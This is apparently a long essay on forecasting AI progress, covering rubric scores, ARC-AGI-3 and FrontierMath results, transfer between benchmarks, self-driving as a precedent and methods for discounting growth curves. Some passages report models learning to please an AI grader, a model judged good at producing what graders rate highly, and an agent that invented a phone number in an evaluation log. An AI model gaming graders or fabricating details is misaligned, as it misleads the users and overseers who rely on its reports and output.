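A rubric score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing these jobs. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements first. There is also a statistical reason. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

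| Requirements met | Tasks with no faults |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real faults tend to occur together, so the true figures would differ. But the pattern explains how a model can improve for a long time while finishing almost nothing to standard, and then start finishing most tasks within a short period. A forecaster who counted only finished tasks would see no progress at first and could then be badly surprised.

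Epoch has already removed one task, basic charting, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The removal is reasonable for a test meant to find what AI can't yet do, but it lowers the average. Keeping charting as a twelfth task with a perfect score would have raised an average of 65% to about 68%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, models could keep failing the test year after year while AI takes over more of the organisation's work.

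The standard is also strict, since human employees often revise a first draft after comments. Even in METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written code. Blind grading of work by Epoch's own staff on the same rubrics would show how much of the missing 35% is a gap between AI and people.

### Why automatic feedback favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs grades for a very large number of attempts, and some tasks take far less work to grade than others. A programming task can be graded by a set of tests. If the tests take one minute and a company runs them on a thousand machines, it gets 1.44 million grades a day. If a researcher needs two hours to assess the design of an evaluation, the company would need 360,000 researchers working eight-hour days to produce as many grades. For some decisions, such as the choice of a research direction, more graders would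 not help, because nobody knows whether the choice was good until months later.

Human grades are also less consistent. Suppose an expert can pick the better of two research plans 60% of the time. A company would need a majority vote of about 65 such experts to be 95% sure which plan is better, assuming their mistakes are independent. One run of a good test suite can show which of two programs is better. If the company uses another AI model as a cheaper judge, training may teach the model being trained to write plans that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are better.

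A rate gap is plausible because the advantage recurs with every round of training, but it is not certain. Models learn some general skills from checkable tasks, such as recovering from a failed step, which may help with other work. Developers can also turn part of a judgment task into a checkable one. For example, a plan for an experiment is hard to grade as a whole, but a program can check whether the output limit leaves enough room for an answer. That check would have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake.

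### Signs that judgment is improving

Models have clearly improved at some work that needs judgment. METR's ratings for evaluation design rose within a year, and Epoch handed over part of its charting to models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 for something impressive to show readers and got a video with a twist ending on the first attempt. He saw creativity and judgment in it and thought it was close to the work of a human expert. He also found that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Its weaknesses, he found, have become harder to describe and are no longer simple errors. Because the video is a single example that he chose to publish, it shows what the model can do at its best but not how often it does so.

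In an earlier post in the same series, from September, OpenAI wrote that its agents were taking on more complex research tasks and succeeding more often. It said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. The agents' growing success is therefore stronger evidence of progress in carrying out research than in directing it.

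METR's two ratings are too imprecise to establish whether judgment is improving as fast as performance on checkable tasks. A tenfold increase in the time horizon is 3.3 doublings, which at a β of 0.6 adds about 2 units of ability on the logistic scale. If "clearly below the bar" meant that 12% of a model's designs were acceptable and "borderline" means 50%, evaluation design also gained about 2 units in a year, and the two kinds of work improved at the same rate. But if "clearly below the bar" meant 30%, evaluation design gained only about 0.85 units, less than half as fast.

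METR could narrow this down by having the same researchers grade old and new designs together, without knowing which model wrote each one, and reporting the share that were acceptable. This would take many designs and a lot of its researchers' time. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain hard to establish.

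## When progress on selected tests did carry over

Forecasters can also err by discounting a growth curve. In 2025 and 2026, AI models mastered several tests designed to be hard for AI, then solved famous mathematical problems that nobody had chosen for a test. Forecasters who had dismissed the earlier scores as narrow were badly surprised.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests made of puzzles that people can solve with almost no prior knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the third version, which consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers included it only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. The designers kept 110 games private and made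 them harder than the public ones, with different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores come from the paper and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Results* page and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard-setup score for November is from ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

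The scoring rule makes the rise look more sudden than it was. A level's score is the human number of actions divided by the model's, squared, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score about 7%, roughly what GPT-5.6 got, and one that got stuck only on the last level would score 67%. Still, the models of March and May, which scored below 1%, finished hardly any levels, while GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup finished nearly all of them.

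The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps its private reasoning from turn to turn and summarises the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that the lost reasoning and shortened history help explain why GPT-5.6 struggled to learn during a game, and that OpenAI's models normally run with their reasoning and history intact. GPT-6 Astra's results support this explanation. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the adapted one.

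A forecaster who wants to know what AI products will do should therefore give more weight to the adapted score. That score would deserve less weight if the adaptation had contained hints about the games, but the memory settings contain no game strategy. The designers also tested an adaptation that did, using software that researchers had built around a few public games. With that software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another.

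ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games, because a model might need to explore far more. It reports that this expectation was wrong. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Scores on earlier versions of the test also rose sharply. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, who created the series, as saying that scores on the first version took four years to go from 0% to 5%, and then OpenAI's o3 got 75.7%. In 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treated that score on the second version, along with similar failures, as sufficient evidence against general AI in the very near term. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8% on that version. The post's conclusion may still turn out to be right, but this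 piece of evidence for it held for only about a year and a half. In July 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6* remarked, with some irony about people who extend lines on charts, that doing so would have ARC-AGI-3 saturated by the end of the year, and it was saturated in September.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond such games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful attempts. The tests' designers believe this happened with the first two versions, perhaps unintentionally. As evidence, they cite a Google model that used the tests' colour codes in its reasoning without having been told them. The third version's private games make this harder but don't rule it out, and public information does not settle whether anyone has done it.

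A good score on the second version of ARC Prize's test was a poor guide to the score on the third, though for the leading developers good results on the third followed soon after. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a small model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the second version and 2.55% on the third, according to ARC Prize. GPT-5.6 had a similar gap in July, and OpenAI's next major model closed it within two months.

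The games are also still a curated domain, with fixed rules, a definite way to win and no time limit between moves. For these reasons, ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but suspected that it would do best where results can be verified and would have many problems with open-ended real tasks. The model's results on Epoch AI's own staff work support this suspicion.

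### From set problems to open ones

Mathematics provides a better test of transfer because it has a large supply of hard problems that predate AI models. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of problems mathematicians wrote for it, with answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is meant to be close to research. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch introduced it in July 2025. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved. The odds of success rose from about 1:19 to about 40:1 in fourteen months, though Epoch revised the problems in between, so the two scores are not from exactly the same set.

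Someone applying the lessons of SWE-bench could have discounted this heavily. A FrontierMath problem has a known answer, and its author was confident that a solution exists and is not hundreds of pages long. An open problem comes with no such assurance, and its solution can't have leaked into the training data. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* already stated at the model's release that it had helped to solve long-standing open problems, and much larger results followed within three months:

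- In October, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers found simpler proofs within days.
- In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.
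- In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

Mathematicians singled out these problems for their importance long before the models existed. The usual objection to a benchmark, that its tasks were chosen because computers do well on them, therefore does not apply. The results are still selected in another way, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list their failed attempts. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture were all still open in late November. The solved problems show how difficult a problem the models can solve, but not what share of open problems they can solve.

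All three results can also be checked. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems but object that solving problems was only ever a proxy for understanding. A forecast of when AI will prove hard theorems needed almost no discount for the difference between test problems and open ones. But a forecast of when AI will do everything mathematicians do, including deciding which questions are worth asking, has to cover work that neither FrontierMath nor these proofs measure.

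Progress in computer security was similar in 2026. Models first beat the UK AI Security Institute's small test network in April, and by December they had beaten its hardest one.

### Scores in familiar and shifted conditions

These cases could be lucky exceptions, so it helps to know how often good performance in one set of conditions goes with good performance in another. Researchers studied this in image recognition before chatbots became popular. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many image classifiers on pictures like those in their training data and on pictures from a shifted source, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Nearly all did worse on the shifted pictures, but they did worse in a very regular way. Once the researchers had rescaled the accuracies, the results lay close to a straight line:

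z(shifted) = a + b × z(familiar)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. It serves the same purpose as the log-odds used earlier. The slope b determines whether the gap is a level gap or a rate gap. Suppose a classifier gets 84% of familiar pictures right and 69% of shifted ones, and its successor gets 97.7% of the familiar ones right. If b is 1, the successor will get 93% of the shifted pictures right, and the gap is a level gap. If b is 0.5, it will get only 84% right, and the gap is a rate gap.

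The line held across different kinds of model, amounts of training data and lengths of training. This supports using a convenient test to track progress under conditions that matter more to forecasters. But Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The relation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from a new hospital, where classifiers with almost the same accuracy on familiar slides could differ widely on the new ones. They explain mathematically that a shift can change how image features vary together, making a previously reliable feature unreliable. Forecasters can find out whether this has happened only by testing models under the shifted conditions.

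*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a comparable result for language models. It tested whether its single capability score could predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relation to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and testing it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62%, and using SWE-bench Verified was worse than using no benchmark at all.

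The relation also worked for later models. It gives the horizon in minutes as

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score. For o3, with a score of 2.51, this comes to 108 minutes, very close to METR's estimate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a score of 2.65, and the scores of leading models were rising by 0.55 a year. Extending that to November 2026 gives a score of 3.34 and a horizon of 38 hours, or between 24 and 66 hours if one allows for the uncertainty in the growth rate. METR's new suite put the best models at about a working week. Someone who had trusted the curve from mostly short test questions would have made an excellent forecast of a quite different measurement.

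A single score misses some differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's models showed the opposite pattern, probably because the companies trained for different purposes. METR's tasks are also mostly checkable, so the successful forecast shows that progress carried over from some checkable tests to another.

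Zhu's study, from August 2026, comes a little closer to paid work. For each of the four benchmarks that imitate such work, Zhu tried to predict the models' scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for release timing and scale alone. Using three separate factors raised the figure only to 81%. The eleven always included the other three work-like benchmarks, so the result does not show that academic tests alone can forecast office work. Zhu did not run the harder test of leaving all four out of the predictors at once.

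### Whether driving is a fair precedent

The main historical argument for a large discount comes from driverless cars, which amazed passengers for years before they could replace a taxi. In 2019 Brooks turned this into an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. It has three steps:

1. An AGI could drive a car wherever a person can.
2. Cars that drive themselves everywhere are 30 to 50 years away, by Chris Urmson's estimate.
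3. AGI is therefore at least that far away, and probably much further, since driving requires only a small part of human intelligence.

Several readers replied that cities could put beacons on the roads or that cars could send each other signals. Brooks agreed that this would probably happen, but pointed out that the argument was about cars on roads as they are.

The argument is valid, but its second step is weak. Urmson's estimate assumed that people would go on developing driverless cars with methods like those of 2019. If AIs that can do AI research as well as the best human researchers arrive first, they could work on driving too, and the estimate would no longer apply. By the same logic, anyone with strong independent evidence that AGI will arrive by 2035 should conclude that cars will drive themselves everywhere by then. Slow progress in driving is evidence for late AGI only to the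 extent that the estimate for driving is more reliable than the estimate for AGI. The argument also applies only to machines that can do "every task", and not to an Automated Coder, which doesn't need to be able to drive.

Critics of short timelines on the Effective Altruism Forum have made a looser version of the argument that avoids part of this difficulty. Driving seems much easier than doing everything a person can do, so they would expect AI to have mastered it early if AGI were only a few years away. They add that robotaxis still depend on mapped areas and remote staff. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for driving until 2022, made the same point about remote staff in an October 2025 interview. He also said that turning an impressive demonstration into a product takes a long time in any field where failures have serious consequences, including some software engineering.

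How much weight this deserves depends on why driving took so long, and one reason is the safety standard. At the human rate implied by Waymo's comparison, about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, a person has one such crash in roughly 50,000 trips of five miles. To match that, a car needs odds of about 50,000 to 1 of avoiding one on each trip. A coding agent can be useful when it succeeds 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, because a programmer can check its results and discard the bad ones. The two standards are more than nine units apart on the logistic scale. Even at two units a year, about the pace implied by a tenfold annual increase in the time horizon, a system would need almost five years to close that gap. Driving could therefore lag far behind coding even if the underlying ability improved equally fast in both.

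This reply supports only forecasts about supervised work. An agent that runs a company's payments or a hospital's records unsupervised has to meet a standard more like the one for driving, and Karpathy's comparison seems right for such uses.

Another reason is that a driving mistake can't be undone. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the software in Waymo's cars, made this point in August 2026 when he argued that better AI offers no shortcut to safe driving. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he said that even the largest models still make things up. Waymo had experimented with systems in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering, the approach that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi favour, and found that these systems alone did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Thirumalai also said that better AI could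 not fully make up for missing sensors or maps, because it can't interpret information it doesn't receive.

Waymo has an interest in this conclusion. Axios notes that the company's lead rests on the years of testing and data that Thirumalai called indispensable, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove him wrong. If he is right, part of the delay in driverless cars comes from sensors, maps and the need to prove safety, and that part is weak evidence of how fast AI is gaining intelligence. A very capable general model also wouldn't bring driverless cars everywhere soon after it arrived, so forecasts of physical work would still need to be much more conservative.

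Regulation and a shortage of data explain less. The freeway ban followed driving failures, and Tesla has collected data from far more cars than Waymo but runs a smaller robotaxi service. The situations that cause trouble are rare in any fleet's data, and a larger fleet also records much more ordinary driving.

Events since 2019 suggest that progress in self-driving is a poor guide to the pace of AI in general, but a fairly good one for work where a system acts in the physical world without supervision and one bad failure outweighs thousands of successes. Models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 to settling century-old conjectures in the time it took Waymo to open and lose its freeway service. There are some early signs of faster progress on physical tasks too. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark on which the previous best was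 20%, though that level of reliability would be unacceptable in a car.

### What the fields with good transfer had in common

*ARC-AGI-3* proposes two conditions under which current models can automate a field: the model has seen enough of the field's knowledge, and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The comparison with driving suggests two more conditions, that retries are easy and that some errors are acceptable.

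| Field | Cheap retries | Automatic feedback | Varied data | Tolerance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the final version |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes, in training | Yes | Yes, if generated | Some |
| Meeting summaries | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Driving | Only in simulation | Partly | Few rare events | Very little |
| Choosing research directions | No | No | Partly | Some |

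Retries and feedback matter most in combination. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, sixty attempts give a 95% chance. A proof checker can easily separate a correct proof from the failures, so a company can get a famous result from a model that usually fails. But a car that handles a closed freeway lane only 5% of the time would have 19 accidents or near-accidents for every success. And without a checker, a researcher with sixty proposed experiments still has to work out which one is good.

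More attempts don't help if p is practically zero, which limits the formula's use in forecasts. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reason. Retries therefore cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where the score counts every action the model takes the first time it plays a game. The model had to be good at learning something new, regardless of what training gave it that ability.

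Automatic feedback can also reward the wrong behavior in training when the check does not capture what people want. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what a user wanted from it. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. What the check rewards often differs from what the user wants in work that needs judgment, but rarely in mathematics, because a formal proof of the right statement is what the user asked for.

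A field can do well without meeting all the conditions, as speech recognition did. A program cannot check a transcript without a human reference, but varied audio and, for meeting summaries, tolerance of error made up for that. Waymo spread from one city to the next for a different reason. It had neither easy retries nor tolerance of error, but most streets in a new city resemble streets where its cars have already driven.

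These conditions come from a handful of fields, picked after the results were known, and they tend to occur together, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributes. They can also change. A field gains automatic feedback when someone writes a good checker for it, as researchers did for mathematics with proof-checking languages such as Lean. A realistic simulator gives robots some of the easy retries that programs have always had. A field that looks like driving today may look more like mathematics in a few years, and its growth rate could then rise without any sign in its past data.

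## How to discount a growth curve

Knowing that a field resembles driving more than mathematics does not yet give a forecaster a date. The forecaster also has to estimate how far performance on the target distribution lags behind the curve, and how fast it is catching up. The following procedure breaks that estimate into steps:

1. Name the target distribution: the tasks, the conditions, their proportions and the level of performance that would count as success.
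2. Separate use from competence. For a ride count, for example, divide out the growth of the fleet.
3. Score each difficulty group separately and weight it by its share of the target, as in the weighted-sum model.
4. Estimate the level gap from the latest results on the harder groups, and the rate gap from results at two or more dates.
5. Set the reliability that the use requires.
6. Count human help, and report success rates with and without it.
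7. Widen the interval for groups with no data.
8. Write the forecast down and score it afterwards.

### Turning a gap into a delay

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know when an AI agent could do its month-end close, which takes an accountant a 40-hour week. On METR's mostly checkable tasks, the best agents already have a 50% time horizon of about a working week. The firm tests them on its own past accounts, where documents are missing and colleagues have to explain odd payments, and finds a horizon of 48 minutes, 50 times shorter.

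If G is the factor by which the horizon has to grow and D is its doubling time on the firm's own work, then

delay = D × log₂(G)

The agent has a 48-minute horizon on the firm's accounts today. Reaching 40 hours would take a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, that takes about 23 months. If it doubles every 20 months, the pace METR found for Tesla's driver assistance, it takes about 9.4 years.

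| Factor to close | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 50 | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 250 | 2.7 years | 4.6 years | 13.3 years |

At the fastest rate, a gap five times as large adds only about nine months to the delay, but a doubling time five times as long multiplies every delay by five. The firm should therefore put more effort into measuring the rate than into refining its estimate of 48 minutes.

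Measuring the rate takes time, though. Suppose each estimate of the horizon could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Over one year, a 4-month doubling time produces 3 doublings and a 20-month doubling time produces 0.6. The combined error of two independent measurements is about 1.4 doublings, so the two ranges overlap. After two years, the expected growth is 6 doublings at the faster rate and 1.2 at the slower one, so the ranges no longer overlap. The firm can avoid most of the wait by testing older models on the same accounts now, if their developers still offer them.

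The firm should also score its messier accounts separately. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the longer tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. It is a good reason to expect lower performance on real work, but not to use a longer doubling time, because performance improved at about the same rate on the messier and less messy halves.

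Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, used chess to show how badly a single domain can mislead. Researchers who measured horizons in chess would have concluded that the computers of the early 1990s could do tasks lasting hours or days. Ho thought METR's doubling time was more informative than its estimate of the current horizon. In the discussion below the article, one reader expected performance to improve more slowly on benchmarks closer to economic output. Thomas Kwa of METR predicted that these benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but that performance on them would improve at similar rates. METR's later comparison of domains contained an example of each pattern, so forecasters can't safely assume either one.

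### Reliability and the slowest necessary task

A 50% success rate may not be enough for the firm. In METR's 2025 data, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put the agent's 80% horizon on the firm's accounts at less than 10 minutes. To reach 40 hours at 80%, the horizon must grow about 250-fold. The higher standard adds about nine months to the forecast if the doubling time is 4 months, and almost four years if it is 20 months.

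Ho roughly estimates that the 99% horizon is about 100 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Requiring the 99% standard would add 27 months or 11 years to the original delay.

The required success rate depends on whether someone checks the work. Suppose the accountant costs $2,000 a month for this job, an agent's attempt costs $100 and checking the result costs $300. If the firm checks every result and the accountant redoes the failures, the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 20% of the time, since (100 + 300)/2,000 = 0.2. If nobody checks and each failure costs the firm $50,000, the agent has to succeed about 96% of the time. If the accountant also makes a $50,000 error in 2% of months, the required rate falls to about 94%. The agent could therefore be worth using with checks years before it could work alone.

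Full automation also requires agents to do every necessary part of the job, so its date depends on the part that takes longest to automate. Suppose agents can already enter invoices, will be able to reconcile accounts in two years and will need nine years to learn to get explanations from colleagues. They will do most of the work within two years, but the firm will still need an accountant for another seven. If the agent takes over 90% of the hours and an accountant does the rest at the old speed, the firm can close its books at most ten times as fast, however fast the agent becomes.

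The slowest part need not be difficult in the usual sense. Ho asked why AI systems with one-hour horizons had not taken over email, when most messages take only a few minutes to write. In his own inbox, he found that the systems lacked information, such as what two people had said in an earlier conversation or what he preferred. Faster progress on writing would not supply that information.

Forecasters can easily be too optimistic about jobs with several necessary parts. If each of five parts has a 50% chance of being automatable by 2030 and the chances are independent, the chance for the whole job is about 3%. If a single advance would make all five automatable, the chance is 50%. But a part that is necessary today may not be necessary later. For example, a firm could require suppliers to send complete electronic records, so that an AI agent would have fewer questions to ask.

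### From activity to useful output

Companies can usually measure how much an AI system produces more easily than how much it helps. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But he concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under all the standard economic models he considers. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

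Asking staff directly has problems too. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that a survey of staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

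Even an accurate measure of researchers' output needs another conversion before it says anything about the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled:

- Capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
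- Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace may require a speed-up of about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's estimate, though self-reports are weak evidence. The estimate is very uncertain, but it shows how forecasters can err in either direction. They will be far too optimistic if they expect researchers working ten times as fast to make progress ten times as fast, but if they dismiss a doubling of progress as modest, they will overlook how much automation it may have taken.

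Successes that depended on human help should be counted separately. Suppose the accounting firm's agent completes 70 of 100 test jobs, but an accountant had to answer a question during 20 of those 70. Its success rate is 70% with help and 50% without. On METR's logistic curve, with the β of 0.6 used earlier, that difference is 1.4 doublings of the agent's horizon, so counting the helped jobs as unaided successes would overstate the horizon by a factor of about 2.7.

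Studying a few real jobs closely can show what such help consists of. Kapoor and colleagues call this an *open-world evaluation*: an agent attempts a long task in a real setting, and researchers study its logs instead of relying on a single score. In their App Store test, a person had to step in because the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review process. Developing the app accounted for only $25 of the roughly $1,000 cost, while 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A report that gave only the agent's success and the total cost would have left out the false phone number and made app development look much more expensive than it was.

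Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators document every intervention, publish the logs and report costs. They also acknowledge that open-world evaluations are poor at measuring trends. Results can vary more between runs of one agent than between agents, and the internet changes, so the same test a year later is not strictly comparable. An open-world evaluation is therefore most useful to a forecaster for checking the level gap. It can reveal an obstacle that a benchmark left out, or an ability that a benchmark missed because its budget was too small.

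### How the AI Futures Project gets from trends to dates

The AI Futures Project has published its models and most of its revisions, so outsiders can see which assumptions moved its dates. In its original method, the project first extended METR's time horizons to the length an Automated Coder would need. It then used that length to estimate the necessary *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. Finally, it simulated how partly automated research would speed up further progress.

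AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A significant reason was that it expected AI to speed up research less before then. In April 2026, the group shortened the model's doubling time from 5.5 months to about 4, and lowered the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. With the new doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

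Nobody can measure the horizon an Automated Coder needs, so in August the group added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

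The date depends heavily on the starting value. As a lower bound, Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 1.04 would take almost nine doublings and move the date to 2030. But METR thought its estimate was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, so selection can also make AI look less useful than it is.

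In August, the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. In its assessment of Anthropic less than three months later, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped progress up to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

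They responded with several new forecasts of when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
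| Keep only those runs of the August model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gave a later date when the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than those two figures imply.

The agreement between these dates offers limited reassurance because most of the methods depend on information from Anthropic, and several use its staff's estimates. The August methods had also agreed with each other. If METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold acceleration is right, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.3, and the results would have been much less surprising under the August model.

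The change was still reasonable. METR's evidence went beyond benchmark scores, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The group had discounted AI's effect on research, and the best available measurement suggested that it had discounted it too much. How far the dates should move depends on how well results on well-specified tasks carry over to the rest of research, which outsiders cannot judge because the report is redacted.

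### The February 2026 case for a slowdown

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data in February would have justified a large discount. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison was biased towards the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes, so an error of an hour counted equally for any model, and the few recent models with long horizons dominated the result. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to errors of the same ratio, such as a factor of two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that they tested the S-curve only on the data they used to fit it.

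The fitted curve also implied that horizons would level off below four hours. An S-curve grows fastest at half its final height, and the paper dated that point to 6 June 2025, when leading models had horizons of a little under two hours. METR's whole range for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was above four hours.

Ge and colleagues also modelled a system's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for its basic abilities and one for its ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train for in 2024. Because the curves are multiplied, growth in one can hide a slowdown in the other. In this model, growth in basic abilities peaked in November 2024, and growth in reasoning would peak in June 2026. Progress would then slow unless another breakthrough arrived.

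No slowdown was visible by November 2026, when Faisal's account of METR's update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a broader measure, also rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 155.1 in December and 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. New breakthroughs may explain why growth continued, in which case the two-part model could still be right about how progress works. But a forecaster who used it to predict a slowdown in 2026 would have been wrong.

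In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributed to reasoning models. Both analyses therefore attributed recent growth to reasoning, but they drew different lessons from it. A forecaster should generally prefer Epoch's method, because a flexible curve can fit old points closely and still predict new ones badly.

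### Forecasts that discounted too much

Other forecasters had plausible reasons to expect growth to slow, but those reasons turned out to be wrong or premature. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold each year, about twice the old rate of doubling. It predicted that growth would return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. Growth had not slowed to that pace by November 2026, though it still could in 2027.

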